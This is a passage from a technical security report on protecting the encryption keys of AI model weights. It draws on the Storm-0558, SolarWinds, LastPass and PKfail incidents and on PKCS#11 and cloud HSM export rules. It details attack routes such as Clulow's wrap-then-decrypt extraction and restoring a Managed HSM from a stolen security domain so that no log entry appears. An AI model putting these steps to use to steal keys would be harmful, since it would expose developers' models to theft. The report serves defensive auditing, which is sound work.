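The most specific evidence is in an undated Microsoft white paper written after the intrusion, *Secure Identities*. *Secure Identities* says that in 2016 an engineer would generate a key pair by calling software from a secure workstation, then copy the private key into "secure, encrypted storage". It does not identify this storage, but it describes HSM storage for all signing keys as something that Microsoft "now" aims to achieve. It also warns that with any manual process a person could save or copy a key to the wrong place. An engineer cannot make that mistake with a key that the hardware never outputs.

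Microsoft's hypothesis that a crash dump could have contained the key also implies that its software held the key in memory while signing. If the signing process had sent each token to an HSM and received back a signature, the private key would not have been in its memory, and a crash dump of that process could not have contained it. The Board found that Microsoft had "insufficiently protected" the consumer key material. It recommended isolated storage, in HSMs where feasible, and noted that each mechanism it recommended would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion.

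An HSM could still have been involved at some point in the key's history. The software that created the key could have used one and then exported the private half, or an HSM could have protected the encrypted storage. But if the private key was also in ordinary memory, the HSM would not have stopped someone from copying it from there.

The case is therefore poor evidence that thieves can extract keys from HSMs, but better evidence about keys that software must hold to work, in an environment its owner believes is isolated. Data keys for model weights are in this category because a server needs them in memory, much as Microsoft's signing process seems to have needed its key.

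### Repairs without a known cause

Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, cleared stored data that depended on it, and fixed the validation flaw. It also replaced its other consumer and enterprise signing keys with new ones from the enterprise system, which it considered safer.

Microsoft's larger repairs are part of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme announced in November 2023. SecurityWeek reported that the original plan was to move identity signing keys into HSMs and confidential computing, Microsoft's term for processing inside TEEs. Microsoft's white paper added three aims: no human would handle signing keys, the signing systems would make no backups or automatic crash dumps, and every key would last at most four weeks.

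The four-week limit would have stopped this attack however the key was stolen in 2021. Even if the group had copied a new key on August 31, 2021, the key would have expired by the end of September, more than 19 months before the first known forged token.

Microsoft has published four progress reports since then. The token figures in the table cover tokens that Entra ID issued for Microsoft's own applications.

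| Report | Protection of signing keys | Tokens checked by Microsoft's standard library | Progress across the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | All current consumer and Entra ID keys in the public and US government clouds created in HSM-based storage | Over 73% | No comparable count |
| April 2025 | Consumer signing service moved to confidential virtual machines, Entra ID under way | 90% | 5 of 28 objectives nearly complete, 11 with significant progress |
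| November 2025 | About 95% of Entra ID signing machines moved | Over 94% | 5 of 28 nearly complete, 12 with significant progress |
| July 2026 | No new figure in the announcement | No new figure in the announcement | 3 at their target, 3 nearly complete, 12 with significant progress |

Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) describes the first and largest step, a system that generates, stores and rotates the keys automatically with Azure's managed HSM service. The keys then in use had been created inside the new system, which is better than importing old ones because copies of an imported key may already exist elsewhere.

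In April 2025, Microsoft reported that it had also moved the service that signs consumer tokens to *confidential virtual machines*, which are virtual machines inside a TEE. Evidently, storing the keys in HSMs had not been enough. According to the white paper, the move was meant to keep the key secret even if someone on the host tries to read the machine's memory. That protection would be unnecessary if the key never entered the machine's memory, so the HSMs probably store the keys while software outside them does at least some of the signing. If so, Microsoft's arrangement is much like the designs for model weights, where an HSM guards a key at rest and a TEE guards it in use.

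The reason may be speed. The Board acknowledged that traditional HSMs might not be practical at some scales, and an identity service for more than a billion people is a plausible example. Microsoft has since designed a security chip, Azure Integrated HSM, that sits in the server. Software can use a key without the key leaving the chip, and without the delay of contacting an HSM over the network. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) presents the chip as protection for cloud and AI workloads.

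The validation flaw arose because developers misunderstood what their library checked. To address this, Microsoft increasingly used one standard library, which checked more than 94% of the tokens by November 2025. Other code still checked the rest and could contain a similar mistake. Microsoft had also begun adding proprietary data to its tokens so that it could recognise forgeries, but only a limited number of services used this in September 2024.

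Microsoft now requires its services to keep security logs for at least two years. That alone would not have shown how Storm-0558 got the key, because logs going back two years from the State Department's 2023 call would have begun in mid-June 2021, after the April crash and the first weeks of the engineer's compromise. Two-year retention works better when keys are replaced often. If a key lasts four weeks, the logs cover its entire life, and Microsoft reported in 2024 that its identity logs did cover the full life of current signing keys.

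All these figures come from Microsoft, and it is difficult to judge from outside whether the programme is working, according to Practical 365, a website about Microsoft's business software. The latest figures are also less informative about signing keys. *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the July 2026 report, gives 99.97% for phishing-resistant logins and 98.7% for the isolation of credentials between environments. Both protections would make the 2021 intrusion harder to repeat, but the figures don't measure how well Microsoft protects its signing keys.

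No later finding has established how the key was stolen. In April 2025, Microsoft still referred to the attack routes that "we suspect the actor used", and its July 2026 announcement does not address the question. BTW Media reviewed the public record and also concluded that the route is unknown and that presenting the crash dump as proven overstates the evidence.

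## Keys marked exportable and keys wrapped for export

Microsoft's stolen signing key seems to have been in ordinary memory at some point. A key stored in an HSM can also get out, because HSMs have commands for exporting keys. Companies use these commands to copy a key to a second HSM or to move to another supplier. Each key has settings that determine whether an export succeeds. If those settings are too permissive, a caller can obtain the key without attacking the hardware.

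### The settings that decide whether a key may leave

Programs usually control HSMs through PKCS#11, a set of standard commands that dates from 1995 and also covers smart cards and USB security tokens. Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, call it the most popular standard interface for HSMs. According to Clulow (2003), its designers wanted to give applications a common way to communicate with portable devices and to let several applications share one device. The standards body OASIS has maintained PKCS#11 since 2012.

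PKCS#11 attaches a list of attributes to each key, most of them a simple yes or no. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025) defines the ones that govern export:

| Attribute | Meaning of "yes" | Changes after creation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | The HSM will not output the key unencrypted | From no to yes only |
| Extractable | The HSM may output the key encrypted under another key | From yes to no only |
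| Always-sensitive | The key has been sensitive for its whole life | None by users, since the HSM keeps this record |
| Never-extractable | The key has never been extractable | None by users, since the HSM keeps this record |
| Wrap-with-trusted | The key may leave only under a key marked trusted | From no to yes only |
| Trusted | Keys with wrap-with-trusted may leave under this key | Only an administrator, the Security Officer, can set it to yes |

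In PKCS#11, a key that is both sensitive and extractable can leave the HSM only in encrypted form. A *non-exportable key* is one that is not extractable, so it cannot leave in any form, even if it is not marked sensitive.

The one-way rules stop an intruder from weakening a well-protected key, but they can also make a key look safer than it is. Suppose an engineer creates an extractable wrapping key in January, exports a copy in February and switches the attribute off in March. In April, an auditor who checks only whether the key is extractable will conclude that it cannot leave the HSM. The never-extractable attribute will still be "no", which shows that the key could once be exported, but not whether anyone exported it.

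The specification's defaults are also permissive. A new symmetric key is not marked sensitive unless the program requests it, and wrap-with-trusted is off by default for every key.

### How a permitted export can reveal the key

In a *wrapped export*, the HSM encrypts one key under another and outputs the result. PKCS#11 calls the second key a wrapping key whatever its purpose, but here it is clearer to call it the *outer key*, $o$. If the key leaving the HSM is the developer's wrapping key $k$, the caller receives

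$w = E_o(k)$.

The HSM exports $k$ wrapped under $o$ if $k$ is extractable and $o$ has permission to wrap other keys. If $k$ has the wrap-with-trusted attribute, $o$ must also be marked trusted. The caller can then store the wrapped key $w$ or send it to another HSM that holds $o$. Nobody can read $k$ from $w$ without $o$, so the export should be safe as long as $o$ stays in hardware.

Clulow found a simple way around this. An outer key may also have permission to decrypt ordinary data. The HSM does not distinguish an encrypted key from any other encrypted data, so a caller who submits $w$ for decryption gets back

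$D_o(w) = k$

in readable form. Both commands are permitted. The attribute that forbids the HSM to output $k$ unencrypted is still set, and the caller has $k$ anyway.

The weakness also works in reverse. If a key is allowed to both encrypt data and import wrapped keys, a caller can import a wrapping key whose value they already know, then export protected keys under it.

Forbidding any key from having both the wrap and decrypt permissions is not enough, as Focardi and Luccio explain. PKCS#11 lets users switch permissions on and off, so a key could have one today and the other tomorrow. Permissions also belong to each stored copy of a key, not to its value. Two copies of the same outer key, in one HSM or in two, can therefore follow the rule while one allows wrapping and the other allows decryption.

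An ordinary user can create a new outer key with both permissions, so the caller doesn't need to find one that was carelessly configured. The developer therefore has to set the right attributes on $k$, the key that needs protection. If $k$ is non-exportable, the HSM rejects the first command, so there is nothing for the second to decrypt.

This matters to a developer who runs a KMS on top of its own HSM. The KMS logs the requests it receives and uses its own HSM credentials to carry them out. An intruder who steals those credentials can send commands directly to the HSM. If $k$ is extractable and lacks wrap-with-trusted, the intruder can export it, and it protects every model under it. The KMS log will contain no entry for the theft, which only a log kept by the HSM itself could show.

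### The test of commercial tokens

Clulow's attack was based on the standard, and manufacturers could have built devices that refused the commands it used. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues, 2010) tested whether they had. Its tool, Tookan, tests which commands a device supports and builds a model of the device's behaviour. A program called a model checker then searches the model for a sequence of commands that reveals a protected key, and Tookan tries that sequence on the device.

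The team tested 17 commercially available tokens. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functions. The results page of secgroup, the team's research group in Venice, has since grown to 18 devices (12 USB tokens and six smart cards), of which 10 are vulnerable.

Every device in the sample that could export sensitive keys was vulnerable. The others avoided the problem by not offering that function.

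Many of the failures were cruder than Clulow's. The page lists the first weakness that Tookan found in each device:

| First weakness found | Devices |
|---|---|
| The device output a sensitive key when asked for its value | 6 |
| A caller could wrap a key and then decrypt it | 3 |
| The device output the value of a key marked unextractable | 1 |

In seven of the ten cases, the attribute was set correctly but the device ignored it, violating the standard. A developer who reads "sensitive: yes" in an HSM's settings is trusting that the manufacturer implemented the rule.

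This result is limited evidence about the security of model weights, because the sample consisted of small personal devices from about 2010. The HSMs in a data centre are larger, more expensive and more thoroughly tested. The closest product in the sample was a software simulator of an HSM made by Eracom, which was also vulnerable. The team reported its findings to manufacturers at least five months before publishing, so some of these products have probably changed.

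More recent work confirms that the standard still permits the dangerous combination. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) describes a tool that automatically finds such weaknesses and writes a working demonstration. It quickly found the wrap-and-decrypt weakness in a PKCS#11 configuration. But the researchers had built each test configuration to contain exactly one vulnerable key, so the experiment doesn't show how many HSMs in use have one.

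### What the standard changed afterwards

Version 2.20 of PKCS#11, the *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, appeared in June 2004, the year after Clulow's paper, and already included the wrap-with-trusted attribute. According to Focardi and Luccio's assessment of version 3.0, this is still the only mechanism in the standard that can prevent these attacks on a key that must remain exportable. The standard did not require it for sensitive keys or explain how to create or manage the trusted keys it depends on.

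Researchers have also proposed a more fundamental fix, which is to include a key's attributes in the encrypted export. A key that was only allowed to wrap other keys would then have the same restriction when it was imported again, and nobody could give a second copy a conflicting role. A 2016 proposal on an OASIS mailing list would have allowed this, but Focardi and Luccio reported in 2021 that the standard still lacked this feature, despite several attempts to add it.

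OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.1* (2023) became an official standard in July 2023. Its successor, version 3.2, became a committee specification in November 2025, and OASIS (2026) invited public comments on it until 17 May 2026. The new version has separate commands for authenticated wrapping, which lets the receiving HSM detect whether anyone altered an exported key in transit. Authenticated wrapping does not by itself stop one key from having permission both to wrap keys and to decrypt data.

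The official advice to programmers has hardly changed. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) warns that rogue software could steal a user's PIN or change the commands sent to a device, but says this cannot compromise sensitive keys, because "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". The attribute does stay set, but rogue software with a stolen PIN could still expose the key by sending the two commands that Clulow described, which the guide's security section does not mention. Focardi and Luccio had criticised the same sentence in the 2014 edition.

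Some manufacturers have added their own protections. Thales' *PKCS#11 attributes* describes an extra "export" permission for outer keys. It works like the normal permission to wrap, except that only the Security Officer can grant it. Entrust's HSM documentation presents the trusted attributes as a guard against an untrusted party wrapping a key and removing it. Focardi and Luccio see two drawbacks in any non-standard addition: software written for one HSM may not work with another, and outside researchers often cannot check the design.

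### A configuration that researchers proved safe

Focardi and Luccio therefore looked for a way to use the standard commands safely. They divide the HSM's users into three roles. Applications log in as normal users. Key managers create the outer keys, and the Security Officer marks those keys as trusted. The rules are short:

1. Every important key is either non-exportable or has wrap-with-trusted set from the moment of its creation.
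2. The Security Officer marks a key as trusted only if a key manager created it.
3. A trusted key may wrap and unwrap other keys and do nothing else, at any time in its life.
4. A trusted key is itself non-exportable.
5. The HSM generates each trusted key afresh, so that nobody can import one whose value they know.

The third rule blocks Clulow's attack, because no trusted key can decrypt data. The fourth prevents someone from exporting a trusted key and bringing it back with different permissions.

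They then modelled the central part of PKCS#11 in Tamarin, a program for proving security properties. They proved that, with any number of users, keys and sessions, an attacker who controls every normal user and can send any of their commands never learns a protected key. The model includes symmetric keys, the type that normally encrypts data keys, but not the private keys that sign login tokens.

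The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the key managers or the Security Officer. That is reasonable against a thief who has broken into one application, but much less so against an intruder who controls a company's administrator accounts, particularly as one person may hold both roles.

Even when the assumption holds, an attacker can still use the keys while connected. An attacker who controls an application that is allowed to decrypt data keys can have the HSM decrypt them one at a time. The configuration ensures that the attacker can no longer do this once the access ends, and that every use passes through a device that can log it. Focardi and Luccio point out that continued access to an HSM is detectable in the medium or long term, whereas someone with a copy of its keys can use them elsewhere and is much harder to detect.

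### What the large cloud services allow

A developer who rents key storage gets the cloud company's export rules, and these differ a good deal.

| Service | Which stored keys can leave | Who can take them out | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | None | Nobody | No export to log, but one entry for each data key released |
| AWS CloudHSM | Keys marked extractable | An HSM user with rights over the key, within the limits of its attributes | One entry for the wrap command in the HSM's audit log |
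| Azure Key Vault Premium and Managed HSM | Keys created as exportable | A caller with permission whose attestation satisfies the key's release policy | One entry per release, if the customer has turned on logging |
| Google Cloud KMS | None | Nobody | No export to log, and decryptions appear only if the customer has turned on data access logging |

AWS KMS and Google Cloud KMS have no command that exports a wrapping key, so their customers are not exposed to the weakness in PKCS#11. Data keys still leave the KMS, because envelope encryption requires it. Developers can rely on Google's record of decryptions only if someone has switched on the right category of logs, because by default the KMS can decrypt a data key without leaving an entry the customer can read.

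CloudHSM gives the customer a real HSM with the PKCS#11 commands, so the key attributes the customer sets determine which keys can leave it. In 2021, it was the only cloud HSM Focardi and Luccio knew of whose documentation suggested using wrap-with-trusted, although the advice did not mention the attacks. Focardi and Luccio's configuration works on CloudHSM because a key's owner can share it with other users, who can use it but not change its attributes.

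CloudHSM's audit log records management commands, including key wrapping, but not everyday encryption and decryption. If someone used Clulow's method, the log would include the export but not the decryption that made the key readable, and the export would look like part of an ordinary backup.

Azure's secure key release resembles the key release described earlier for data keys. The customer marks a key as exportable when creating it and must attach a policy that defines which attested environments may receive it. Unless the customer makes the policy permanent, an administrator with enough rights can relax it, which is the same weakness as an editable KMS policy.

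AWS and Google keep the wrapping key and release data keys, while Azure can release the wrapping key itself. Suppose a developer protects the data keys of ten models with one exportable Azure key, and a TEE obtains that key once. The program in the TEE can then unwrap all ten data keys without contacting Azure again, so the log has one entry instead of the ten it would have if the service kept the wrapping key. That entry doesn't identify which of the ten models the program opened. A developer can restore most of this detail by giving each model its own exportable key, or can make the wrapping key non-exportable and have Azure unwrap each data key.

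### The signing keys stolen in the SolarWinds campaign

In 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The hackers broke further into far fewer networks, and in some of them copied a signing key from Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS).

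AD FS is Microsoft software that companies run on their own servers so that employees can use their office login for cloud services. Like the identity system that Storm-0558 exploited, it signs login tokens, so anyone who steals its private key can forge them. Security researchers had described this attack in 2017 and called it Golden SAML, after the token format.

The key was exportable because large companies run AD FS on several servers, and each of them has to sign with the same key. In the normal setup, AD FS therefore keeps the private key encrypted in a configuration database that the servers share, and the account that runs AD FS can decrypt it. An intruder who gained that account's privileges could decrypt it too, without sending an export command to hardware, because no HSM was involved.

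The hackers could then sign tokens on their own computers. AD FS had no record of issuing those tokens, but the cloud service still recorded the logins. A company that kept both sets of records could look for cloud logins with no matching token from AD FS. No such comparison is possible for weights that a thief decrypts offline.

AD FS can use a signing key held in an HSM. If the HSM had generated the key as non-exportable, the hackers could not have obtained it by copying the database, and a single intrusion would not have let them forge tokens from outside the network for months afterward.

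It would not have stopped them from forging tokens altogether. An intruder who controls an AD FS server can request signatures from the HSM just as AD FS does, and the HSM cannot check whether the employee named in a token logged in. But each forgery would have required continued access to the victim's network, which would have created more chances of discovery, and removing the intruder would have ended the forgeries. Focardi and Luccio draw the same distinction for companies that issue website certificates. If an intruder only used the HSM, the company can revoke the false certificates, but if the root key leaked, the company has to revoke that key and every certificate signed with it.

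In some networks the hackers used other methods, such as changing the settings that determine which signing keys the cloud service trusts, or adding their own login credentials to existing cloud applications. Keeping the original key in an HSM does not prevent either method.

For an AI developer, the AD FS case supports putting wrapping keys in hardware and making them non-exportable, because a KMS, like AD FS, can work by sending small requests to an HSM. The case is less useful for data keys, which have to enter a server's memory.

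### Which exports leave a last entry

An export through a service that logs it, such as an Azure key release or a CloudHSM wrap command, leaves a dated entry in the log. An auditor can rely on the log to cover every use of the key before that date, provided that no other copy existed, but not every use after it.

The severity of the gap depends on the outer key. If a second HSM generated the outer key and blocks its export, the exported key is usable only inside HSMs that hold the outer key, and the auditor also needs their logs, where the record continues. If the outer key belongs to an attested TEE, the copy should be confined to an approved program. If a person knows the outer key, or if it can also decrypt data, the developer should treat the export as an unencrypted copy. If a log entry records a successful wrap but doesn't identify the outer key, the auditor can't tell which case applies.

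Other copies may leave no entry at all:

- A key that nobody marked as sensitive can leave in response to an ordinary request to read its value, which a log limited to management commands may omit.
- A key in a software store, like the AD FS keys, can leave when someone reads a database. Windows can record access to the material that decrypts it, but only if an administrator has set up that auditing beforehand.
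- Someone may have exported the key before logging began, or the developer may since have deleted the relevant logs.

In the last of these cases, the never-extractable attribute can partly replace the missing log. If an HSM generated the key and reports that it was never extractable, there was no permitted wrapped export for the missing part of the log to record. If the attribute is "no", the developer has to search for export entries across the whole period in which the key could have left the HSM, and a log that starts after the key was created cannot rule out an earlier export.

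## Imported keys, backups and other software copies

A non-exportable key can still have copies outside its HSM. Marking a key non-exportable only makes the HSM reject export commands. It does not affect copies made before the key entered the HSM, and it does not necessarily keep the key out of backups. An older AWS guide to CloudHSM says that non-exportable keys can never leave the device in plaintext, and that customers can copy them to another region by cloning their HSMs.

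### A key that starts in software

A developer that wants to create its own wrapping key can generate it elsewhere and import it. With AWS KMS, this takes four steps:

1. An engineer generates 32 random bytes on a computer.
2. The engineer downloads a public key from the KMS and encrypts the bytes under it.
3. The engineer uploads the result, which the KMS decrypts inside an HSM.
4. Someone deletes the original bytes from the computer, or doesn't.

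After the third step, AWS can truthfully state that the key never leaves its HSMs in plaintext and that only the customer's access policies determine who can use it, but both statements apply only to the copy in AWS. Anyone who copied the bytes from the engineer's computer has the same key and can use it regardless of those policies.

AWS's *Special considerations for imported key material* makes the customer responsible for generating the key with good randomness. The example in AWS's import instructions generates the key with OpenSSL, a common software library. Another AWS guide accepts this method but recommends generating the key in an HSM or a hardened key management system. That is safer, but the HSM that generates the key still has to export it, so the developer has to protect the key there too.

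AWS doesn't expect customers to carry out the fourth step. It tries to keep imported keys available but doesn't guarantee that it won't lose them, so it tells the customer to keep the "only failsafe copy". AWS even lists keeping the original outside AWS for the key's whole life as one reason to import a key.

A customer can also delete an imported key from the KMS by hand and restore it later. A key that the KMS generated has a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before deletion, after which nobody can recover it. Deleting an imported key is therefore poor evidence that the key is gone. If a developer retires a model and shows a regulator the deletion entry, the regulator learns only that the KMS can no longer use its copy.

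AWS promises that imported asymmetric and HMAC keys also work outside its service, but it makes no such promise for the symmetric keys that normally wrap data keys. A thief with an imported symmetric key might therefore have to work out how the KMS formats a wrapped data key before unwrapping it. That takes some effort, but a developer should not rely on it for secrecy.

PKCS#11's never-extractable attribute gives an auditor a clue. HSMs set it to "no" for every imported key, because they cannot check where the key was before import.

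### Backups that only another HSM can open

A key generated inside the HSM has no original copy outside it, but the HSM may fail, so it needs a backup. CloudHSM makes one every day and whenever the customer adds or removes an HSM, according to AWS (2020). The HSM encrypts the backup, which contains its users, keys and policies, before sending it out, and AWS states that it has no key to decrypt the backup. According to an older answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, customers cannot download these backups and can restore them only to genuine HSMs in their own AWS cloud account.

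Someone who copies such a file cannot read it, so the key has not escaped. But the backup lets a second HSM use the key. AWS explains that a customer can create a new group of HSMs, called a cluster, from a backup. According to another AWS guide, the customer can first copy the backup to another region.

An intruder who controls a developer's AWS account and has a login for its HSMs could create a second cluster from a recent backup and use it to unwrap data keys. The developer's own KMS sends its requests to the first cluster, so the KMS log would not show these operations, and CloudHSM's audit log does not record everyday decryption. The clearest trace would be the second cluster's creation, which should appear in the AWS account's log, but an auditor who looks only at key releases would miss it.

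Old backups make this easier. AWS advises customers to delete them because inactive users and expired login credentials could otherwise give access to sensitive data. An engineer who left in March may have no login on the current HSM but still have one in February's backup. A deleted key also survives in every backup made while it was on the HSM. To remove it completely, the developer has to delete it from the HSM and then delete all existing backups. Since 2020, CloudHSM has been able to delete expired backups automatically.

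### Backups that people can open

Azure Managed HSM also has a recovery file, the *security domain*, which a quorum of people can open together. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* says the file holds everything needed to rebuild the HSM from scratch, including its credentials, data-wrapping key and an initial backup. The customer has to download this file before the HSM will work. Microsoft cannot recover it if the customer loses it.

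Before the download, the customer creates at least three RSA key pairs and sends Microsoft the public keys. The customer also chooses a *quorum*, the number of private keys required to open the file. The HSM encrypts the file with a symmetric key, splits that key into shares and encrypts each share with a different public key.

The splitting method is *Shamir's secret sharing*. To require three shares out of five, the system hides the secret $s$ in a quadratic with two random coefficients, $a$ and $b$:

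$f(x) = s + ax + bx^2$.

The five holders get $f(1)$ to $f(5)$. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three holders can calculate $s$. Real systems use enormous numbers, but the method also works with remainders after division by 17. If $s = 7$, $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, the shares are 14, 10, 12, 3 and 0. The first three holders calculate

$3 \times 14 - 3 \times 10 + 12 = 24$,

which leaves 7 when divided by 17. Without the third share, the first two holders know only that the secret is 12 plus an unknown number from 0 to 16, again after division by 17. Every value of $s$ is still equally likely, so two shares reveal nothing.

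Now suppose that a developer gives the five private keys to five employees, and three of them collude, or one attacker steals three of the keys. According to the disaster recovery guide from Microsoft, they also need the security domain file and a full backup of the HSM. They can then do the following:

1. They create a new Managed HSM with themselves as administrators and put it in recovery mode. It gives them a public key.
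2. On a computer that can be offline, they open the security domain with the three private keys and encrypt it again to the new HSM's public key.
3. They upload the result and restore the developer's backup to the new HSM.

The new HSM contains every key in the backup, with the original attributes. A non-exportable wrapping key still can't be exported, but the three can use their own HSM to unwrap any data key they have copied. The developer's HSM receives no request, so it logs nothing. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* warns of this attack and treats even a lost security domain as compromised.

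The second step of this procedure decrypts the contents of the security domain, including the HSM's credentials and data-wrapping key, on an ordinary computer. The procedure never shows the three holders a wrapping key in plaintext, but I would not rely on the hardware to stop skilled attackers during that step.

Microsoft recommends a quorum of at least three, but an example on the same page has four holders and a quorum of two. The sample command in a Microsoft quick-start guide sets a quorum of two out of three. Developers who copy these examples will have weaker protection than Microsoft recommends.

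A single administrator can also get around the quorum. Anyone with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the security domain again, encrypted to a new set of public keys. An administrator who created all the new key pairs holds every share. Microsoft recommends alerts for this operation, so a developer that follows the advice should notice the download. Three colluding holders who already have the original file don't need to download it again, so they wouldn't trigger this alert.

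The same download command lets a developer replace the shares after a holder leaves or loses a device. This changes the keys that protect the security domain but not the security domain itself, so thieves who already have the old file and three old private keys can still open that file. Microsoft's remedy is to move to a new HSM and re-encrypt everything.

### The keys in LastPass's password vaults

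Some companies save a recovery key where trusted employees can find it. LastPass, which makes a password manager, did this with the keys to its own backups. The most detailed account is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which fined the company's British subsidiary £1,228,283.

LastPass kept backups of its customer database in AWS storage. To read them, a thief needed three things:

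- the storage key that encrypted the backups, which LastPass kept in encrypted form in a code repository
- the key that decrypted the storage key, which four senior employees had in their work password vaults
- an AWS access key, which LastPass kept outside the repository.

This resembles envelope encryption, with the storage key as the data key. But the key that served as the wrapping key was stored in password vaults rather than an HSM.

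In August 2022, a thief compromised a LastPass developer's laptop and copied 14 of the company's roughly 200 code repositories, which contained the encrypted storage key. An AWS alert exposed the intrusion on 11 August. LastPass replaced the unencrypted credentials in the stolen code and, from 16 to 18 August, its AWS access keys. It believed the storage key was safe because the key to decrypt it was kept elsewhere.

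The thief was already trying to get that key too. On 12 August, the thief used a known flaw in Plex, a media program, to install a keylogger on the home computer of one of the four employees. The keylogger captured the employee's master password, which opened both a personal vault and a work vault. The thief used a stolen cookie to get past the second login check. On 20 August, two days after LastPass had finished replacing its access keys, the thief exported the contents of the work vault. Alberta OIPC's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a decision by the Canadian province's privacy regulator, quotes LastPass as saying that the contents included notes with the access and decryption keys for production backups.

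AWS's logs recorded the thief copying the backups between 19 August and 22 September. LastPass gave a narrower period, 8 to 22 September, for five pieces of the database. Nobody noticed at the time, because the thief used genuine credentials and imitated the employee's normal activity. AWS raised the next alert when the thief tried something unusual for that account on 15 October, 57 days after the copying began and 23 days after it ended.

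The alert went to a mailing list with one LastPass engineer on it. The other recipients worked for GoTo, the company LastPass was separating from, and the two groups were unsure who should respond. LastPass's security team heard of the alert on 2 November. On 15 December, further information from AWS confirmed that the database had been stolen.

The thief obtained the email addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK and the vault data of 1,216,107. A second layer of encryption, based on each customer's master password, protects the passwords in a vault. LastPass never had the master passwords, so the thief could not steal them from its employees. The ICO saw no evidence that the thief had read the protected vault data. This is weak reassurance, because a thief can guess master passwords on a private computer, where LastPass cannot log the attempts.

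Storing keys separately from backups helps only if a thief who reaches one cannot also reach the other. It did not protect two other sets of backups. In *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, LastPass chief executive Toubba (2023) reported that the thief had also taken an encrypted database of login data and its separately stored decryption key. In January 2023, GoTo disclosed the theft of encrypted backups together with an encryption key, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

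LastPass could reconstruct the copying because the backups were on AWS's servers and AWS decrypted them during the download. If a developer encrypted model weights before storing them, the storage logs could record only the download, not the decryption.

### A test key in shipped products

In the case known as PKfail, some manufacturers shipped computers with test keys whose certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". The keys were for Secure Boot, a feature of many computers that checks the signature on startup software before running it. A master key, the *Platform Key*, controls which signatures the computer accepts. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers, gave them test Platform Keys and expected them to replace these with their own.

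On 25 July 2024, *PKfail*, by the firmware security company Binarly, revealed that the private half of one test key was in a public GitHub repository. Binarly suspected that an employee of a device manufacturer had posted it. The key was in an encrypted file with a four-character password. If each character can be any of the 95 on a standard keyboard, there are about 81 million such passwords. A computer that tries 10,000 per second would get through them all in less than two and a half hours.

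Anyone with this private key could run malicious code at startup on a device that trusted the key. Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware files and found untrusted test keys in more than 10%. It listed almost 900 affected devices and 22 different keys. The affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024.

These totals include test keys that nobody is known to have leaked. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, counted the leaked key separately in a second sample of files that users had uploaded to Binarly's free scanner. Of 10,095 files, 791 contained a test key. The leaked key was the most common, appearing in 230 files. The affected products included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

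Binarly (2025) dates the leak to 2023, but TechSpot dates it to 2022. Binarly found the problem when it noticed the words "DO NOT TRUST" in some firmware while developing a Secure Boot feature, not through a log of key use. It could then search for other devices with the same keys because every device contains the public half of its Platform Key. A symmetric wrapping key has no public half, so researchers could not search for AI developers using a leaked one.

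An AI developer could make the same mistake by importing a sample key from a test system into a production HSM. The HSM would protect the key like any other, and the KMS would log each use of it in the HSM, but everyone with access to the test system could have a copy. Binarly advised manufacturers to replace test keys and generate the new ones securely, for example in an HSM.

### Losing a key or leaking it

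Companies keep copies of encryption keys because losing the only copy of a key means losing the data it encrypts. Microsoft warns that a customer who loses the security domain may lose access permanently. If LastPass had lost the only key to its backups, it could not have restored data from them.

More copies of a key reduce the risk of losing it but increase the risk of a leak. As an illustration, suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of leaking their copy or share and a 5% chance of losing it.

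| Arrangement | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that nobody can recover the key |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Four full copies, as at LastPass | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| Two of three shares | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Two of four shares | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Three of five shares | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Giving four people full copies of the key almost eliminates the risk of loss but nearly quadruples the risk of a leak. With these numbers, four copies are better than one only if losing the key would do at least 2.7 times as much harm as leaking it. Splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, reduces both risks to about a fortieth of those for a single copy.

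The calculation assumes that the holders' risks are independent, and it is too optimistic if they are connected. If all five keep their private keys in the same password manager, a single intrusion could expose every share. Microsoft tells customers to keep the keys offline, on separate devices in different places, which makes the assumption more realistic.

For model weights, leaking a key is often much worse than losing one, because nobody can take the weights back from a thief. A developer that runs a model in several places usually has several copies of the files. If each copy has its own wrapping key and one key is lost, the developer can make a replacement from another copy, though the service may be down while the files are copied and encrypted.

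A developer can therefore do without recovery copies of the wrapping keys for its running servers. It can generate the keys in HSMs, allow only backups that only another HSM can open, and accept that it may occasionally lose a key. Azure customers must download a security domain, but they could destroy the private keys that open it. Microsoft advises against losing those private keys, and without them the developer could not rebuild the HSM after a regional disaster. That may be acceptable if the weights exist elsewhere.

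This works only if the other copies are independent. If ten encrypted copies share one wrapping key, losing that key makes them all unreadable. Giving each copy its own key is not much safer if the keys are all in one cloud account and an intruder can delete them. A customised version of a model may exist in only one place, in which case losing its key would destroy it.

At least one copy of the weights therefore needs a key that the developer can recover. Three-of-five shares are a sensible choice for that key, because the developer will rarely need to open the copy and can wait for three people to come together. But the copy contains the same weights as those on the servers, so a thief who obtains it and three shares gains just as much. An auditor has to ask where the five shares are, even if every key on the running servers is non-exportable.

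## Keys in memory, crash dumps and snapshots

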